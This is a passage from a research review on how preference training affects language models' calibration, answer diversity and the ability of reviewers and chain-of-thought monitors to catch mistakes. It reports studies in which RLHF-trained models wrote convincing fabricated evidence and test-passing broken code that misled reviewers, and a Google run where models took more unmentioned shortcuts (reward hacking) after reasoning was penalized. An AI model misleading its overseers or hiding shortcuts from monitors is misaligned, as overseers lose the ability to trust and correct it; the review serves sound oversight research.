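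Reasoning before answering also broke the calibration, making models underconfident on some problems and overconfident on others. Base models that reasoned through school math problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of their answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones. A company that uses agreement among a reasoning model's answers to measure confidence would therefore need to recalibrate that measure for each kind of task.

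Disagreement among a model's answers can still be useful when it is poorly calibrated, because the questions with more disagreement could still be the ones with more errors. It is useless if every question gets uniform answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) counted how often ten answers to the same TruthfulQA question all fell into one group. On 200 questions, this happened 1% of the time for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% for the assistant version. The rate was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and only 0.5% for a finished Tülu 3 model.

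Liu attributes the uniformity to DPO because, in a line of Mistral models, the share of questions with uniform answers was zero for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. This is weak evidence, because with 200 questions the rise after DPO is from three uniform questions to eight. The change in Qwen3 is much larger, but it covers all of the model's later training, so we can't tell from Liu's figures which stage caused it. The count also depends on how one groups the answers. Across all 790 questions, the Qwen3 assistant gave uniform answers to 40% when Liu compared spelling and 79% when Liu compared meaning with embeddings.

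Liu also reports that disagreement had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the uniform questions, which follows from the definition because those questions all have the same score. In a more informative comparison, Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. They also found that 68% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors recurred when they sampled ten more answers. But if the AUROCs also come from answers selected for high confidence, as the resampled errors were, that selection would explain some of the drop.

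A model can still show other signs of doubt when its answers agree. On Liu's uniform questions, the spread of the model's next-word probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.60, only slightly better than chance. On school math problems, the AUROC was 0.72. The Qwen3 assistant's accuracy was 84.4% across all its answers and 93.2% on the half with the lowest spread. Accuracy was even higher on the shortest half, at 96.0%, probably because the model wrote more when a problem was difficult.

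*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports the reverse pattern, in which disagreement among sampled answers indicates doubt that token probabilities don't show. In its example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave the answer "D" a probability above 99.9%, but five samples came out as D, A, B, D and C. At that probability, five samples would include a different answer less than 1% of the time, so the two measurements probably used different prompts or temperatures. The example therefore doesn't establish that disagreement is the better signal.

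A coding model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that vague instructions made a model's programs disagree more on average, but on a large fraction of tasks the model produced equivalent programs that were all wrong. Drawing more samples helped somewhat but took more compute. The paper tested finished models, so preference optimization may not be the cause. A model that learned a misconception from thousands of web pages would also repeat it every time.

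### Does grading reward confident guessing?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance could encourage confident guessing, regardless of what raters prefer. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

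A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if it is three.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards sharpening as well as guessing. The calibrated model described earlier gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%. If it samples from its own probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but if it always gives its preferred answer, it is right 60% of the time. Grading therefore pushes the model toward giving that answer every time, and the 40% chance of error can then no longer be seen in its probabilities or its repeated answers.

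Two of the training results fit this account better than they fit the idea that raters like confidence. In Tülu 3, confident errors kept increasing during RLVR, where an automatic check supplies the reward. In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO harmed calibration even though the preferred answers were the correct ones.

The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence ratings even when the answers were identical, whereas a right-or-wrong check would have scored those answers equally. Preferences are therefore a likelier cause of inflated ratings than right-or-wrong grading, though either kind of reward can sharpen probabilities.

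## Does polish hide mistakes from the people who check the work?

A model's confidence can be accurate but useless to a reader who never sees it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a perfectly calibrated model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", the reader can't tell that the answers need checking. Reviewers then have to look for signs of a mistake, such as a hedge, a contradiction or a step that doesn't follow. Critics worry that preference optimization removes these signs without removing the mistakes.

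For polish to hide mistakes from reviewers, rough spots must have been more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and reviewers must have relied on them to find mistakes. Training must also have removed the rough spots faster than it removed the mistakes.

An invented example shows why it matters how fast training removes rough spots relative to errors. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers and six of the right ones have a rough spot, and a reviewer rejects all 26. Of the 74 answers the reviewer accepts, 20, or 27%, are wrong. After training, 35 answers are wrong, but only three of those have a rough spot, and none of the right ones do. The reviewer now accepts 97 answers, of which 32, or 33%, are wrong, even though the model makes fewer errors. If training had instead cut the number of wrong answers to 15 and removed every rough spot, the reviewer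 would accept all 100 answers, and only 15% would be wrong.

### Are rough answers more often wrong?

Rough wording carries some information about mistakes. In tests from 2023 and 2026, models were right less often when they hedged. Disagreement among a model's repeated answers can also be a sign of a mistake.

Most of that evidence on hedging comes from models that had already been through later training. A base model's hedges are harder to interpret because it learned to write "I'm not sure, but" by predicting text in which people had written it. The phrase may reflect the kind of page the model is continuing more than its chance of being right. The model might hedge a fact it nearly always gets right when the prompt looks like a forum thread, and state a guess flatly when the prompt looks like an encyclopedia. Base models are well calibrated, but researchers didn't measure this from the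 wording of answers, so it doesn't show whether their hedges are reliable. A reviewer would lose little if training removed hedges that only imitate a genre.

Faults in an argument are more direct evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the mistakes models made before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, in one case arguing for option A and then concluding in favor of option B. It also invented evidence, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. Its wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer ran, or contained a line that would obviously crash. These observations come from individual examples and reviewers' comments, so they don't establish how often right answers had the same faults.

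### Did the signs disappear faster than the mistakes?

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of the whole argument, because they measured both how often the model was right and how often people thought it was.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answers. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

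Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and had been through SFT. For the questions, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on ordinary preference data from votes on Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena).

Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, reviewed answers to the questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students reviewed the programs. Reviewers had three minutes per question, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

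RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved of the models' work more often. The last column of the table below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
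| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The figures mostly rule out the possibility that reviewers became more lenient toward all answers, right and wrong. Approving one more wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving one more right answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. So if accuracy stayed exactly the same, the rise in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in approved right answers is half their difference. For programs, the two rates rose by 14.3 and 14.4 points, so practically all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. For questions with the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5. With the Chatbot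 Arena reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 8 points and approved right answers by about 1.

Most reviewers made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. This was true of 71 to 76% of those checking answers to questions, depending on the reward, and nine of the ten students checking programs. With so few students, the result for programs is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

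Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers worked in a pilot study. Those reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program therefore got full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, the two that the most programs from the starting model could pass. As in RLVR, the check is automatic, but passing it falls well short of showing that a program is correct.

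They defend the choice by showing that the reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different reviewers' verdicts. But the verdicts also correlated with true correctness, at 0.49. A reward fitted to real verdicts might have kept some pressure toward programs that work on hard inputs, whereas two easy tests add no further pressure once a program passes them. The programming result is therefore good evidence about training against a weak check, but weaker evidence about human preferences.

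The Chatbot Arena result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one small model on one kind of question. The votes also covered all sorts of requests, so the reward model may have been poor at judging arguments about long passages. A developer with a better reward model might see accuracy rise along with approval.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled reviewers far less often. So mistakes had become harder to spot because the original reward didn't always match correctness, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

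DeVilling's *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay without experiments, makes the broader claim that truth has no influence on RLHF training because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone. That claim is too strong. Reviewers' verdicts on programs partly tracked correctness, even under time pressure, and OpenAI instructed its InstructGPT raters to reward humility. A reward can contain some information about truth and still be higher for an answer that only looks right.

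### What do reviewers rely on?

The question reviewers had three minutes, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the reviewers had to rely on the model's argument and could hardly have checked the answers thoroughly. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics on its benefits to national economies, and a reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. With the task-specific reward, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

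Those reviewers also marked more of the wrong arguments as certainly correct. The student programmers mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from reporting 50%, so these ratings aren't true probabilities.

The programs misled reviewers in a different way. After RLHF, a wrong program could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full test set and the starting model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's passed every test the reviewer tried. Reviewers checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests, with more variety.

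The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so they weren't polished in the usual sense. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that divide up a program. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic fell back on testing, which the training had prepared the model for. By contrast, the starting model had put the faulty step of one program in a separate function, where reviewers could easily find it.

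In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted the marking, and people also preferred the more assertive outputs. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Hosking and colleagues also found evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately assertive, which they describe as preliminary.

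Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) showed people explanations that differed in length and stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters for preference optimization because RLHF models tend to write longer answers than the SFT models they start from.

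The same participants did respond sensibly to stated doubt. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence more than "I am somewhat sure", which lowered it more than a confident explanation. In all three experiments, the data were more than 100 times as probable if the wording affected confidence as if it didn't (Bayes factors above 100). People in the trivia game also seldom relied on hedged answers. Together, these results are good evidence that readers take hedges into account when answers include them.

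How much polish matters depends on how else a reviewer can check the work. A reviewer who runs all 34 of a program's tests doesn't need to care how the code reads, but one with three minutes to check a long document has little besides the wording to go on.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Overseers can also check a model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected (AUROC 0.993) flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when given a trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance at detecting the RLHF model's incorrect programs. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehavior may therefore miss mistakes that ordinary training has made convincing.

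Visible reasoning is easier to inspect because it may reveal that a model is guessing, or that it plans to make a test pass without solving the problem, a shortcut called reward hacking. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors who read the reasoning caught more misbehavior than monitors who saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations did not help anyone. A likely reason for the difference is that a model uses its reasoning to reach the answer, whereas it can write an explanation after the answer is fixed.

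Visible reasoning is therefore valuable only as long as training doesn't reward the model for how that reasoning reads. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

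If those features are a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the 126. The number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore still have seen most of the shortcuts, but it would have missed about four times as many as before. The 61% drop in vocabulary greatly exaggerates the improvement and is a poor measure of how much went unseen.

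A similar run, done after Google hid the reasoning from whatever assigned the penalty, supports the view that the penalty was the cause. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The incident shows that training can remove a warning sign while the problem grows. But the penalty targeted one specific behavior and didn't come from people's general preferences, so the incident doesn't show that ordinary preference data has this effect on reasoning.

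OpenAI had a similar accident with a milder result. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders could read the chain of thought (CoT) during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage.

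Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this. Redwood, an AI safety organization, saw an early draft and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Graders' scores did not measurably change when they saw the reasoning, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

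The remaining concern is that training may suppress things a model rarely writes. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected training episodes and gets a worse grade each time. The affected grader handled 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would involve about 15 episodes in a million. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would probably detect that, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. Redwood considers such suppression plausible but unlikely, putting the probability at perhaps 3%.

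The results of the two accidents don't contradict each other. At Google, the penalty applied directly to what the model wrote about shortcuts, while the reasoning visible to OpenAI's graders seems to have had little effect on their scores. Anthropic has reported the same kind of mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

Redwood describes two other ways training can affect a model's reasoning, which may matter more than accidental grading. First, rewarding only the final answer can still change how a model reasons, because habits learned in writing answers carry over to the reasoning. Second, developers use SFT on text from earlier models, so a new model can inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Through the first route, ordinary preference optimization could make reasoning smoother and less revealing even if no judge ever read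 it.

The KL penalty might also contribute. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses. Two models learned to do so anyway, but only the one trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its actions. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the starting model's, which would rarely include a plan to cheat, while the reward changed the behavior. With a single run of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

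### Causes other than preference training

A model's written reasoning can become less revealing for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, since a monitor can't read steps that never appear. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, an ability it might also use to get past a monitor.

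Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting text, could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

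Part of the problem therefore begins in pretraining, so a developer who dropped preference optimization would still face it.

The effect of later training is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with more training after the base stage, and that it was surprisingly low in several leading models. Its November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the kind of training. More training after the base stage therefore does not always make reasoning easier to disguise. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

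### Can training make work easier to check?

Rough writing can also hide mistakes, as the badly structured programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment show. A reviewer who has to untangle a confused argument has less time to test it. A clear answer that gives its claim, its evidence and where to find that evidence can expose a mistake quickly.

Developers can train for clarity directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write correct solutions to school math problems that a smaller model could verify. People working under time pressure also judged these solutions more accurately. The researchers also trained the model to write wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier, and people became worse at judging those. Training a model to convince a verifier therefore made its solutions easier or harder for people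 to judge, depending on whether the reward also required the solutions to be correct.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a related method for visible reasoning. It rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning can predict the output better than someone who sees only the prompt. For a single answer y with reasoning c and prompt x, the gain is

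log₂(P(y | c, x) / P(y | x))

If the reasoning raises a reader's probability for the model's final answer from 25% to 75%, the gain is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Reasoning unrelated to the answer has a gain of zero. The method doesn't need correct answers or a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to get past a particular monitor.

The researchers tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one because earlier training had compressed it, one because training against a monitor had taught the model to hide things, and one because of fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict.

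This could repair damage like that in Google's run, where the reasoning left out what the model was doing. It wouldn't necessarily help with mistakes the model doesn't recognize. A consistent argument for option B predicts the answer B perfectly, even if B is wrong. Wen and colleagues' reviewers were most easily misled by wrong answers with consistent arguments.

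## Can training keep both quality and candor?

The preference objective has no term for expressed doubt, and the KL penalty protects variety only weakly. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing the training pairs, the penalty or the reward. Most of their methods address either variety or doubt, so success in preserving one is weak evidence that the other is preserved too.

### Different pairs or a different penalty

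The simplest remedy keeps the DPO loss and changes which answers are paired for training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, but their method, DivPO, pairs the rarest answer near the top of the score range with the most common one near the bottom. A threshold ρ sets how close to the top or bottom an answer must score. If coffee jokes score from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any joke scoring at least 7 can be the preferred answer, so a rare gap-year joke scoring 7.5 could replace a "mugged" joke scoring 10.

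In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers counted the different names, cities and jobs in 10,000 attempts and divided each count by the number of correctly formatted descriptions. The average across the three was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods trained on freshly generated answers. Nearly all the trained models' descriptions were correctly formatted, and a reward model scored both methods about the same. But this was an easy case, because every correctly formatted description earned the same reward during training, including rare ones.

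The trade-off appeared when the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their reward scores were 6.4% lower. The researchers also tested whole stories, but the original Llama model wrote them from the trained models' lists, so the test doesn't show that a model trained with DivPO writes more varied stories. The story measures also depended on wording, and other researchers have found uniform emotional arcs in stories from models trained to preserve diversity.

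Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, changes the objective to

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

Here H(π) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that were improbable under the starting model. If α equals β, the two terms add up to the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy is

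π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

In the earlier example of two synonyms, 55% of raters preferred one, and the optimal model used it 98% of the time at β = 0.05. Raising only α to 0.1 lowers this rate to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 55%, matching the raters.

Raising α also shrinks the exponent on π₀. At α = 1 and β = 0.05, an answer that was a million times as likely as another under the starting model keeps an advantage of only about two to one. Much of the model's fluency comes from the starting probabilities, so quality should fall. Slocum and colleagues found that it did at high values of α, though the output never became mostly nonsense. Their best results came from values of α between β and 1.

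In theory, the method amounts to raising the temperature for whole answers instead of for each word. It therefore keeps the best answers the most likely, which word-by-word temperature doesn't guarantee. Across all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, it gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher temperatures. In six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling method the researchers tried.

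The gains and losses were clearest in math. On the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts per problem, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and models with more entropy did worse with a single attempt. A user who reads only one answer would therefore often be better off with DPO.

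### Paying for difference

Another approach makes variety part of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method in which the model writes eight answers to a prompt and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If five of the eight are the "mugged" joke and the other three are all different, each "mugged" joke differs from three of the seven others and keeps 43% of its score. The other three jokes keep their full scores but gain nothing extra, so a bad joke still gets a low reward even if it is unusual.

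The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first column of numbers shows how many distinct meanings appeared among answers to the same request. The second shows how often GPT-4o judged the model's answers better than a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
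| Quality reward only, no rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| DARLING with rescaling | 3.35 | 51.6% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The standard algorithm divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences between answers. DARLING leaves out this rescaling step. That change alone accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points by which DARLING beat ordinary training on quality, but for very little of the gain in variety.

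Rewarding four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer worked less well, and the number of distinct answers reached only 3.59. On math problems, the model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Another team got weaker results from DARLING. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B with the original recipe. The average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 55%. The paper proposes a rival method, so the team may have put less effort into tuning DARLING.

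That rival method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 1" to the prompt. During training, the model answers the same request in each of six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage overly long answers and switching languages. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original.

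Developers can leave the role out when a question has one right answer. But someone who asks for one joke without specifying a role also gets the model's standard behavior. The user or the software has to ask for several roles to benefit from the training.

Without visible reasoning, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the rise came from two multiple-choice tests. The original model already did far better on both when it could reason first, so the training may not have taught it much. With visible reasoning, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on school math fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. On NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests, the embedding distance between answers tripled, but their quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

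One example shows how a model can replace one habit with another. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A count of distinct titles would give this a perfect score for variety, but a reader would notice the repeated "night" and might doubt that all four books are staples of such lists.

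### Setting the mix of answers

Some methods specify the range of answers a model should give instead of rewarding any difference. Springer and colleagues take that range from the base model's training text. They label passages of that text with short tags for features such as topic, people and location, and train the base model to write the tags before each passage. During SFT, each example answer comes with tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning which tags the SFT examples favor. When a user asks for a story, the model first draws tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then writes a story to fit.

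Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56 on a measure of how evenly features such as genre and location were spread. Ordinary SFT lowered the score to 6.88, while the tagged version scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss. In smaller models, the tagged version recovered between 56% and 73%. Its average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT's at every size.

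The main drawback is that developers have to add the tags during pretraining. When the researchers added them only at SFT, variety stayed close to the ordinary SFT level. They also didn't test preference optimization. A reward for the finished story could still teach the model to prefer certain tags, unless developers also protected the tags at that stage.

For questions of opinion, Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mix of views. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a penalty when the views in a model's answers differ from a target mix q. If β is the weight of the usual KL penalty, w the weight of the new one and p the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, the optimal mix is proportional to

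p^(β/(β + w)) · q^(w/(β + w))

If ordinary RLHF would make the model take one side 98% of the time and the target is an even split, setting β = 0.05 and w = 1 would reduce that to about 55%. In theory, the penalty changes only how often each view appears, and the reward still determines the choice among answers with the same view.

The researchers used a judge model to place each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values. In each of two preliminary experiments, they rewarded one side of one scale and set a target mix of answers for another. The answers moved closer to the target mix in both experiments, with KL divergence from it falling from 0.58 to 0.24 in one and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. On the scale without a target, the model became one-sided as usual. In one experiment, its probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. The method therefore protects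 only the differences of opinion that a developer lists in advance.

The experiments also matched the mix across all relevant questions combined, not for each one. A model could meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Two people who asked the same question would still get the same view.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

None of these methods directly rewards a model for saying how sure it is. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high confidence ratings, and they tested two ways to correct that bias. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of answers with high and low ratings attached, teaching it to prefer a high rating on answers that won the original comparison and a low rating on answers that lost.

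The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares the score r with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if the model claims full confidence and loses a point if it claims none. The adjustment reverses for an answer that scores one point below average.

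Neither method requires a known correct answer, so developers can use both on open-ended requests. But PPO-C treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it above average, even though it may not be correct. The adjustment is also linear in the confidence rating s, so the best rating is always 0 or 1. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating full confidence.

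PPO-C helped more with calibration error than with finding mistakes. When a Llama 3 model answered commonsense questions directly, its calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF and 0.05 with PPO-C, and its accuracy was slightly higher with PPO-C. The AUROC was 0.58 in both cases, so the model's confidence ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC never exceeded 0.70 with either method on any of the six datasets. Scores on two general chat benchmarks changed little.

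Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that favors intermediate ratings when they are accurate:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.35 for 50% and 0.20 for 100%. Small errors therefore reduce the reward only slightly.

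Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the full formula, that strategy scores zero, while a model that states its confidence accurately scores p², which rises with accuracy. Damani and colleagues report that their method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on tasks unlike those in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

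This method needs checkable answers because c must record whether the answer is right. If c came from a reviewer's verdict, the model would learn to state its chance of being approved. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted 65% of one model's wrong answers to questions about long passages. On questions like those, the model would learn to report about 65% confidence in wrong answers. For an essay or advice, there may be no single fact for c to record.

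### Training hedges on a reader's decisions

A confidence percentage after a short answer is easy to score, but people usually read sentences. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model to hedge based on how its wording affects a listener. The model answers trivia questions in its own words, and a second model, without access to the right answer, accepts or rejects each reply based on its wording. The training pairs favor right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects, which encourages hedging when an answer is wrong and discourages it when the answer is right.

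People who then judged the answers accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones as before. This is some of the best evidence that training can make a model's expressions of uncertainty useful to readers. But the method needs an answer key, and trivia questions are much easier to check than most of what people ask assistants.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to paragraphs. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to answers to related questions, and the model gets more reward when those probabilities are accurate. The model can express different degrees of doubt about different claims in one answer. A Llama 2 model trained this way produced better-calibrated writing than models trained for factual accuracy alone, with comparable accuracy.

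### Confessions

Besides doubt about a fact, a model may leave out that it ignored an instruction or made a test pass without solving the problem. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, describe OpenAI's attempt to have a model report such failures separately. After its main answer, the model is asked to report whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards that report only for honesty, and the result doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

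This separation removes a reason to hide failures. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, admitting a shortcut there could lower the reward. Admitting one in a confession carries no penalty and can earn a reward.

OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5 Thinking with tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases. But it often confessed even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly. Confessions also don't make the main answer more candid, so they help only someone who asks for the report and reads it. They are least useful when the model hasn't detected its own mistake and so can't report it.

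### What developers ask of their models

Developers already call for calibrated language in their written rules. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganized version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version makes honesty and transparency one of five central values and drops much of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

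The squared-error reward produces the same order as the 2025 ranking, if declining to answer earns zero:

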